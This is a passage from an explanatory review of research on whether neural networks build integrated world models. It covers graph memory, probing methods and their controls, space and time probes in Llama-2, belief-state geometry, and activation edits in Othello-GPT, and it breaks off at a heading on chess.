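A table of separate links can't easily explain this. The network would have to trace the arm back from its tip, one link at a time, before producing its first output. Some graphs required as many as ten steps, while the language models trained on invented spouses had failed at two. Such a chain is also hard to learn. A network that has learned nine of the ten steps may still give a wrong answer, so training does little to reward partial progress.

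Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that the network stores the links in another way. They contrast two kinds of memory by the score f(u, v) that a network gives to point v when its input is point u. In **associative memory**, the score is

f(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where Φ(u) is the list of numbers that represents u, and W is a table of links. The representations are arbitrary, and the score is high only when training linked the two points. In **geometric memory**, the score is

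f(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The network records links by giving linked points similar representations, rather than by keeping a separate table. As a result, points connected through a chain of links also get fairly similar representations, even if they never appeared together in training.

One can build a geometric memory of the five-square line by hand. Place squares 1 to 5 around part of a circle, at 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° and 120°. The score for two squares is the cosine of the angle between them:

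| Distance between squares | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 moves | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 moves | 0 | 0 |
| 4 moves | 0 | −0.50 |

Both memories give neighbouring squares higher scores than squares farther apart. (In the geometric memory, a square scores even higher with itself, so the network must also learn to suppress that answer.) But only the geometric scores show how far apart two squares are when they aren't neighbours. A system with this memory could determine that 2 and 5 are three moves apart without looking up the steps between them.

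On the path-star graph, the network can find the opening step by choosing the neighbour of the centre that is most similar to the tip. The representations fit this explanation, because the two ends of an arm were more similar to each other than to points on other arms. The same pattern appeared in networks that had learned only single links and no paths. After later training on the opening step for some arms, these networks also did well on unseen arms.

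The links contain enough information to produce such a geometry. Suppose we give each square on the line a number so that linked squares have numbers as close together as possible, while keeping the average at zero and the overall spread fixed. The resulting numbers are proportional to 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59 and −0.95, which put the squares in order. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a simplified two-layer network learned patterns of this kind from links alone.

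It is still unclear why larger networks learn a geometry instead of a table of links. They have room for a table, and they can learn one if the researchers freeze the points' representations. In a small example, a table formed after two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. For graphs like the path-star, the geometry also doesn't save much space, because it takes at least half as much storage as the table.

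This result makes the distinction between memorisation and integration less clear. The labels are arbitrary, so the network can't work out one link from the others and has to memorise them all. But it can store them in a form that also relates points it never saw together. A network that has memorised every link without compressing the training data may therefore still have an integrated representation and be able to answer new questions about the whole graph.

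However, the evidence comes from fairly small networks and artificial graphs, and nobody knows how far it applies to facts in ordinary language. The large path-star graphs also required training on each link in both directions, because of the reversal curse. The geometry was less tidy in transformers than in the two-layer network, perhaps because transformers also store some links in a table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have no clear way to separate the two kinds of memory in a deep network.

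The form of the training data may matter too. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks learned graphs of fewer than 500 points from whole paths. The networks could reproduce those paths and parts of them, but couldn't find new paths. On the five-square line, such a network could reproduce part of the trip from 1 to 3 but couldn't get from 2 to 4. They suspect that the networks failed because they had never learned the links individually.

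### Recall limits and familiar examples

There is good evidence that language models represent the facts and only have trouble retrieving them. The models trained on invented spouses could combine the facts once they wrote the bridge down, so they had clearly learned the facts. But an integrated representation has to be usable for many different questions. If a model can name Hay as Russ's spouse but can't use that representation to look up her birthplace, it has both facts without having an integrated representation of Hay.

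The defence is stronger when a question requires more steps than a transformer can perform at once with its fixed number of layers. Even a person with a perfect street map needs time to work out a long route. Letting the model write out its steps removes this limit, but it also lets a system pass with only a table of separate facts, so it is best to test a model both ways. If it succeeds without writing out steps, that is good evidence that it can combine facts internally. Failure under the same condition is only weak evidence that it has no integrated representation.

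Sceptics can object that the successes depend on similar training examples, and for several of the results this objection is serious. When two invented facts appeared in the same document, a model could have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the network succeeded with new pairs only when it had already been trained to use the facts in other combinations. A model can also use a shortcut and real two-step reasoning at the same time. According to Balesni and colleagues, researchers who traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 found both.

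The objection is much weaker for the fictional people with real favourite languages, because no document could have linked those people to the answers. It is also weak for the path-star graph, where no training example connected the tip of an unseen arm to its opening step. In both cases, the networks had practised the parts but had to produce the tested combinations themselves. On the path-star graph, they had also practised the same task on other arms.

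## Reading the state of the environment from internal activity

A system may answer a new question correctly without representing the whole environment. Researchers can look for this representation directly by training a probe, a simple function fitted to examples, to read the environment's state from the system's activations. Probes are easy to train and often succeed, but it is harder to determine why they succeed.

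### Training a probe

The tester chooses a property of the environment, such as the token's square on the five-square line, and collects cases where its value is known. The tester runs each case through the trained network, without changing its weights, and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last input token. The tester then trains the probe to predict the property from the activations in some of the cases and scores it on the rest.

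A linear probe predicts

ŷ = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. If the property has several categories, the probe computes a score like this for each one and picks the highest. For a number, such as a latitude, researchers often use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

over the training cases. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual cases.

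For categories, the usual score is accuracy, the share of test cases that the probe gets right. For numbers it is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average value. An R² of 1 means that every prediction is exact, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the average. Because the formula squares the errors, a few very large ones can pull the score down a lot.

A probe can score low even when the network holds the information. Suppose a network stores a token's position on a row of five squares as a single number from 1 to 5. A linear probe for whether the token is at an end will fail, because no single cutoff separates 1 and 5 from 2, 3 and 4.

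How the tester splits the cases between training and testing the probe also matters. Suppose one network holds the square as a single number, and another has five separate units, one for each square. A probe trained on cases from every square reads both networks perfectly. If the tester leaves square 5 out of the training cases, the probe still reads 5 from the single number. From the separate units it predicts about 2.5, the average of the other squares, because it has never learned a weight for the fifth unit. Both networks represent the state, but only the first represents the order of the squares. With the second, the probe got the order from the tester's labels. A random split would not reveal this difference, because it would put cases from every square in both sets.

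### Three controls

The simplest control is to train the same probe on the raw input. On the five-square line, the numbers of Rs and Ls in the input already determine the token's square, so a probe that read the square perfectly from a network's internal activity would not show that the network had learned anything.

This control is useful even when the shortcut is imperfect. Under the changed rules, where an L on square 1 leaves the token in place, the best linear probe on the counts has an R² of 0.75 across the eight possible sequences of three moves. A linear probe that also receives the order of the moves scores 0.875. A probe on a network's activations that scored 0.85 would therefore do worse than a probe on the moves alone, even though 0.85 is a high score.

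A network also spreads its input over hundreds or thousands of activations, which can make a property easier to read even if the weights are random. Li and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the network with a random function that has the same number of outputs. An untrained copy of the network serves the same purpose. On the original line, an untrained transformer that attends equally to every move averages the moves' representations. For sequences of the same length, this average determines the counts, so a probe can find the square even without training the network. In the Manhattan experiment, by contrast, the probe did far worse on an untrained network than on the trained ones.

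The third control uses random labels to measure how much the probe itself can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, a network that represents words in context. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

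| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was no better than the linear one at the real task, but it was much better at memorising. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second. Accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because that layer makes the word easier to recognise.

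Using random labels as a control task also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best way to do it is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained network with a random one. The score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so it isn't a clean measure of the probe's own ability.

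Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish successful internal states from failed ones. A probe could have scored well by identifying a state's position in the text and predicting the usual success rate there. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better than their controls, so they had used information beyond position.

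### Takens's theorem

Physical systems pose a similar problem. Suppose a network receives the angle of a swinging pendulum at regular intervals and learns to predict the next angle. The pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed. If a probe can read the speed from the activations, that does not by itself show that the network has discovered a quantity missing from its input, because the difference between two successive angles is a linear function of the input and already gives the approximate speed.

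A theorem by Floris Takens shows how general this is. Suppose n numbers describe a system's state, the state changes by a smooth rule, and an observer records one number at each step. Under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive observations contains a copy of the full state, meaning that one can convert smoothly between the two. For the pendulum, five successive angles are enough. Li and colleagues point out that a copy of the state found inside a network may therefore seem to have been learned when it was already present in the data.

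Such a result can still be informative, because the theorem guarantees only a smooth conversion, which may be far from linear. The network may have put the state into a form that a linear probe can read. The tester can check this by also training the same probe on a window of raw observations.

### Place and time in language models

In a well-known use of probes on language models, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, historical figures and artworks, as well as news headlines, through the Llama-2 family of language models. They then trained ridge probes to predict, from the models' internal activations, each place's latitude and longitude, or the date when each person died, each artwork was released or each headline was published.

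The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. An item's error is the share of items whose predictions are closer to its correct point than its own prediction is, so random guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the error when the probe was trained without any data from the item's region or period.

| Data | Items | R² | Error, usual split | Error, region or period left out |
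|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

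Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Nonlinear probes added almost nothing.

A model might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could still achieve a high R² by learning each country's coordinates and putting every town at its country's centre, even though the model had no map. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole regions, such as a country, out of the probe's training data. When they left out a country, the probe's error on places there more than doubled but stayed well below the error expected by chance. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not at the right point. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location, and concede that a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

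Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for individual neurons whose weights resembled what the probe had learned, and found some that track location or date by themselves. In the smallest model, one neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks, and setting it to different values changed the decade that the model predicted. Gurnee and Tegmark regard such neurons as very strong evidence because nobody trained the neurons to track dates, although the search for them did use a probe trained on dates.

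### How much do word associations explain?

A record of which words appear together already contains rough geographic information. For example, words that occur near "Marseille" also occur near "Lyon", and few of them occur near "Osaka". Gurnee and Tegmark knew of earlier work on this, but considered it limited to a few hundred well-known cities and fairly weak correlations.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of their analysis with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. He represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words, without running the name through a network. He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which differ even when places or people share a name.

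| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error in place | R², year of death | Typical error in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

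(The typical error is the median. All rows use the same test items, those with a vector for their Wikipedia article.)

Static vectors thus account for much of the published result. The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come very close to Llama on dates. The comparison favours the article vectors, because they are already matched to the right entity for each name and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. R² also understates the difference between Pythia and the article vectors on places, where both score about the same but Pythia's typical error is half as large.

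Barenholtz argues that the language models' advantage lies mostly in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Predicting each place's location as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the Llama probe's. Within countries, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude.

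Another of his results is more favorable to the language models. When he removed everything that a linear function of the country could predict from Llama's activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had probably fit mainly the differences between countries, because they account for most of the error. After he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama's activations contain a fair amount of information about local geography that can't be predicted linearly from the static vectors he tested.

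Every representation did much worse when larger regions were left out. With a whole continent missing from the training data, all of them, including Llama, did worse than a guess at the average location. When the missing continent was the Americas, Llama's typical error in longitude was about 150 degrees. However, longitude jumps from 180 to −180 in the Pacific, so a probe could correctly place the Americas to the east of Asia and still receive a large error. For dates, Llama did slightly better than guessing the average when a long period was missing, with an R² of 0.19.

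*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a theory of why static word vectors do so well. If a continuous quantity such as location governs which words occur together, a linear function can recover that quantity from the vectors. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to Llama-2-7B, fitted many smooth functions of date and location instead of only the coordinates, and found curved structures in the activations. Word associations can shape this richer geometry too, so finding it doesn't settle whether the model has an integrated internal model of its environment.

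The language models may have learned some geography even if this objection is right. Static vectors are not raw input. They are trained on billions of words, and the letters of "Marseille" don't contain its longitude. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models. His results show that summarising word associations can produce a rough map, so finding such a map in a language model is not evidence of anything more elaborate. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and nobody knows how current models would compare with the same baseline.

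### States that change as the text proceeds

A city's location is a fixed fact that a model can store in its weights. The state of a game or a story changes with each sentence, so the model has to work it out from the text. Static word vectors are a less plausible explanation here, because averaging them loses the order of the words.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tested two language models, BART and T5, in two small domains. In Alchemy, the text gives the contents of several beakers, then a series of instructions to pour, drain or mix them. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms and moves objects around. The researchers fine-tuned the models to continue such texts, then trained a probe to judge statements about the current state, such as whether a chest is empty. The text often doesn't say this directly. For example, after "You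 pick up the key", the reader has to infer that the chest that held the key is now empty.

The table shows how often the probe got everything right about one object (or pair of objects), and how often it got the entire state right.

| | Alchemy, one object | Alchemy, entire state | TextWorld, one object | TextWorld, entire state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
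| Best untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The last two rows show that 75% in Alchemy is weaker evidence of tracking than it seems, because many beakers don't change and an untrained network gets nearly 65%. The trained models clearly had some information about the changes, but the probe could seldom recover the whole state. The TextWorld results are stronger. General training on text mattered more than fine-tuning. For single beakers, T5 reached 74.1% without fine-tuning, while networks with only fine-tuning reached at most 62.8%.

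A more recent study, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya et al., 2025), shows what can go wrong without such controls. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 object names and six spatial relations, and trained a probe to identify the relation from the activations at the end of each sentence. The probe was 100% accurate at all three layers they examined, even for objects that were not in its training data.

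But the sentence contains the word "above", so a program that only looked for that word would also be right every time. The study reports no comparison with the raw input, an untrained network or random labels. The perfect score shows only that the internal activity at the end of the sentence contains information about the relation, not that the system has a model of the scene.

Tehenan and colleagues therefore rely more on geometry. If the model represents space, the directions for "above" and "below" should be opposites, and "above" plus "right" should give the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the original activations, this was only roughly true. The sum of "above" and "right" was 67 degrees from the diagonal direction. "Above" was 63 degrees from the exact opposite of "below", and "in front of" was 84 degrees from the exact opposite of "behind". When the researchers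 kept only the few dimensions in which the directions varied most, these angles fell to 7, 12 and 6 degrees.

That improvement is partly a product of the method. Any two different directions, represented by arrows of the same length, become exact opposites if we keep only the dimension in which they differ, whatever the angle between them was. The effect is weaker with six relations and three dimensions, but the same procedure would have to be tried on six unrelated words to show how much of the neat geometry it produces. The activations for the objects are better evidence. In sentences that put the first object above the second, the activations for the second object roughly mirrored those for the first, although no word in the sentence says that the second object is below.

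They also edited the activations, adding the direction for a relation just before the model said where an object was. The model named the intended relation in 74.3% of cases:

| Relation added | Success in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front of | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

So most of these directions affect what the model says. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to isolate because it takes several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, was by far the worst. The edits could also have worked by making the word "above" more probable, without changing any representation of the scene. To test which happened, one could describe three objects, edit the relation between the first two, and ask about an unstated relation that depends on it.

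### A geometry predicted in advance

Finding a pattern in thousands of activations is easier than predicting one. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) predicted what they should find before they looked. Their predictions apply when an observer cannot know the environment's state for certain. The best possible predictor then keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each state the environment could be in.

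Suppose that the token on the five-square line starts on an unknown square, with all five equally probable, and that it chooses at random among its legal moves. After each move, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) · P(x, j | i)

Here b(i) is the old probability of square i, and P(x, j | i) is the probability that a token on square i makes move x and lands on square j. The sign ∝ means one rescales the results to add up to 1.

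| Moves seen | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| R | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| R R | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R R R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| R R R R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Square 2 is the most probable after one R because a token on square 1 has to move right, while a token on square 2, 3 or 4 moves right only half the time.

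Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. Any belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that arise from all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers looked for a linear function that mapped the network's activations to these points. They found a plane in the activations where the points closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the network predicted better when the match was closer.

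This evidence is stronger because the fractal was predicted in advance rather than noticed afterwards. However, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a different fractal in the middle of such a network, before the final layer reached the predicted one. Attention produces the earlier fractal by adding up a fixed vector for each past symbol, with less weight on older symbols. Since a weighted sum of the input can also form a fractal, only a detailed match with the predicted shape distinguishes correct beliefs from such a sum.

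Mess3 is also a fairly easy case because it has three symbols and three hidden states, so the belief can generally be worked out from the probabilities of the next symbol. A network that predicts perfectly then already has the belief in its output, which falls short of what Li and colleagues call an emergent world model. The line with an unknown start would be a harder test, because five separate probabilities can't be worked out from the probability of a single next move.

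### One probe for many wordings, routes and tasks

A probe can recover the state from a network's activations even if the network has no integrated representation of it. The network could store square 2 in one form after R and in another after R R L, and a probe trained on both kinds of sequence might learn to read both forms. A better test is to train the probe on one set of routes and apply it, unchanged, to others. On the line, the tester could train the probe on sequences that reverse direction at most once and test it on sequences that reverse many times.

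The same idea works for wordings and tasks. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any examples of one type of item, such as natural landmarks, then tested them on it. For world places, the probe's error on the 70-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, which suggests that the model represents the locations of cities and landmarks in much the same way. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, although the probe still put the items in roughly the right order.

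They also tried different prompts. Asking for a place's coordinates before giving its name made little difference to the score, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it considerably. These scores measure how readable the location is under each prompt. Showing that the representation itself stays the same would require training a probe with one prompt and testing it with another. Tehenan and colleagues varied the objects but kept the sentence pattern, so they didn't test their probe on new wordings. Little published work seems to test a single probe across different routes to the same state, or across different tasks.

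Even a probe that passes all these tests can miss a lack of integration. Suppose a network's activations for square 2 are (2, 0) after R and (2, 7) after R R L. A probe that reads only the first number gives the right square both times. But if the rest of the network uses the second number to choose its moves, the network will treat the two routes differently. This may be why probes were accurate on the Manhattan networks even though the networks' maps were incoherent.

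A tester can look for this by training another probe to identify the route from activations that all belong to the same square. If the probe does no better than chance, the network has probably merged the routes, though a more complex function might still find a difference. If the probe succeeds, the network has kept some record of the route. That record may be harmless, just as a person can remember how they reached a street corner and still know where they are. It matters if it changes the network's answers about what can happen next, but a probe can't determine whether it does, because a probe only reads the activations.

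## Changing the represented state to see whether behaviour follows

A probe shows that a network's activations contain information about the state. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activations to encode a different state, then check whether the output changes to match. They call this edit to the activations an intervention.

### Why readable information may be unused

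A network can hold the state in one group of activations and compute its answers from another. Transformers are especially likely to carry such unused information because each layer adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. What a layer adds tends to stay there, so a property can remain readable long after the last layer that needed it. A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with the state. If longer sequences in the training data usually end further to the right, a probe for the square may partly read the number of moves, and changing that number would not move the token.

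### From a probe to an edit

The tester first finds where the network seems to represent the state. Often this is a direction, meaning a list of numbers, one for each activation, that a linear probe uses to tell two states apart. The tester then picks another valid state and works out, before running the network, what the output should be there. The simplest edit is

h′ = h + αd

where h is the list of activations, d is the direction and α sets the strength of the edit.

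The tester should compare the edited network's answers with the unedited network's, because some of the unedited network's answers will already be right for the new state. The tester should also try random edits of the same size, because any large disturbance can change the output. In a network with 512 activations, a random direction typically overlaps with a given direction by only about 1/√512, or 4%. A random edit therefore disturbs the activations as much as the intended edit does but barely changes the represented state.

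The choice of the new state matters too. On the five-square line, changing the represented square from 2 to 4 makes no difference to the next move:

| Continuation | From square 2 | From square 4 |
|---|---|---|
| L | Legal | Legal |
| R | Legal | Legal |
| L L | Illegal | Legal |
| R R | Legal | Illegal |

A tester who looked only at the next move would wrongly conclude that the edit from 2 to 4 had failed. An edit from 2 to 1 would show up in the next move, because L becomes illegal. But a system with the end rule could pass that test too, since the tester could switch on its signal for the left end. The edit from 2 to 4 is harder to explain without a representation of the square.

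In the two-move test, the network receives the first move as new input and computes new activations. If it works out its square again from the full list of moves, it will get the real square and the edit will be lost. Editing again after the first move tests whether the network uses the represented square to choose its output. Editing only once also tests whether the network updates that square from one move to the next.

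### Othello-GPT

The best-known board edits come from Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. Every move must flip at least one opposing disc, so legality depends on the current colours of other discs, some of which may have changed several times. The network received each move only as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, each standing for a square. It was not told that there was a board, which squares were neighbours, or that the discs had colours.

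One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Another version used about 140,000 championship games, split between training and testing, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

To check whether the network had memorised sequences, the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training data and trained a new network on 20 million games that began with the other three. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Some of the test positions may have appeared in its training data, because different orders of play can lead to the same board, but it could not have memorised sequences that began with the missing opening.

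Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A nonlinear probe doesn't supply a single direction to add. Instead, the researchers chose one disc, then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the opposite colour:

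x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations and L is the probe's error relative to the new board. The researchers made this edit at the last move, starting in the middle of the network and repeating it at every later layer.

For a new board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move included means a legal one was left out, so any case with a mistake has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the 1,000 test cases contained a mistake.

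In another 1,000 cases, the new board could never arise through legal play. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is hard to explain by memorised sequences, because no game in the training data could have included such a board.

The published results compare the edits with no edit, but not with random edits. This omission matters less than in most experiments because the prediction was so specific. A random edit might well change how the network plays, but it would hardly ever produce the exact set of moves that are legal after one particular disc changes colour.

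The researchers also used edits to find which discs mattered for a move. They changed the represented state of each square in turn and measured how far the probability of the network's chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect of a network that had learned to predict good moves.

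### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. When the labels marked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe was right about 99.6% of squares at the best layer. With black and white as labels, a linear probe never did better than 75.0%. Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in a game gave 61.8%.

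The change of labels matters because colour is a product of two things. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc is black exactly when

m × t = 1

A linear probe can't read the colour even if m and t are both easy to read, because a weighted sum can't compute their product. A tester who tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

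With a linear probe, editing the board takes a single addition at each layer. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to turn an opposing disc there into one of the player's own, and could remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction. The table gives the average number of errors on the edited board.

| Edit | No edit | Nonlinear method | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
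| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

At each layer, one fixed direction for a square worked across games with different histories. The network must therefore represent the owner of a disc in much the same way whichever moves led to the position, as an integrated representation requires. (The edits used the random-game network, which also had near-perfect compression and distinction scores.)

Removing a disc worked best, but it is weaker evidence of a learned model than changing a disc's owner. A square is occupied if its name appears in the list of moves, so the network needs little computation to identify the empty squares. Working out who owns a disc requires tracking all the flips.

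The network also represents which discs the last move flipped. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, errors measured against the board without that flip fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Changing the disc's represented owner directly left far fewer errors.

Some of the network's moves seem not to depend on the complete board. From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, increasingly often as the game went on. This still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough. But changing the represented board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses a shortcut and the board together.

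### Seven models on the same game

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, asked whether the result depended on one small network. They trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text gave no clear advantage and often made the results worse.

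When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of their answers were illegal. If each move had failed independently at the single-move rate, the figure would have been less than 0.2%. As in chess, the single-move score overstates how well these models continue a game, even by one more move.

Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear function that would turn one model's activations into another's. The activations matched closely, in some cases with up to 99% accuracy even without paired examples. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes. The match is good evidence that different designs learn similar representations, but all seven models received the same lists of moves as input, which could explain some of the similarity. It also doesn't show whether a model uses these activations to choose its moves.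 The edits to Othello-GPT remain the better evidence on that point.

### A board built from local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how individual neurons contribute to the model's representation of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one example from that analysis, a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. Other neurons each detect a pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal.

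Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For every neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, counting from zero, trees with at most four questions in a row predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Replacing such neurons with their trees' predictions left the network's moves accurate, while removing the neurons made their accuracy drop sharply.

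The researchers also tested individual rules. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured how often the move's probability fell sharply, first in positions with that pattern and then in positions with only the other one.

| Squares tested | Fall in the move's probability | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
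|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | To less than 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| All 60 | To less than 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 48 outer squares | To less than 10% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| 48 outer squares | To less than 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The paper's summary reports effects 5 to 10 times stronger for the targeted pattern, but that range holds only for the outer squares. Over all 60 squares, the ratio is between 3 and 4. Even on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the targeted positions. The neurons clearly matter for the patterns their rules describe, but the network has other ways to produce the same moves.

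Some researchers take these findings as evidence against a world model. A person can state the rule for flipping discs in one sentence, while Othello-GPT seems to have hundreds of separate rules for particular squares. Balogh and Jelasity cite the 2024 analysis as evidence that the network's world model is fragmented.

But a network can also build a world model from local rules. The five-square line needs only eight, one for each legal step, such as "on square 2, R leads to square 3". If each rule records its result in the same place, and the rest of the system reads the square from there, the eight rules together track position. They are a collection of heuristics if each one instead goes straight from some pattern in the moves to an answer. One can't tell which from a single rule, because the difference is whether the rules share a state.

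In Othello-GPT, the predicted moves mostly follow changes to the represented board. Layers 0 to 4 build the board, and layers 5 and 6 use it to find legal moves. Changing one disc on the represented board correctly changes the whole set of predicted legal moves, including moves in different directions, so many rules must use the same board. This would count as a world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's 2025 definition, which doesn't restrict how a network computes the state. The late-game shortcuts are better described as heuristics, since they seem to find legal moves without the complete board.

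A drawback of building a board from local rules is that the network has to learn each rule from examples, so it may have none for a pattern that was rare in training. "Fragmented" is therefore a fair description of how Othello-GPT computes the board, but it describes the resulting board much less well, at least after training on 20 million random games.

### A disagreement about chess

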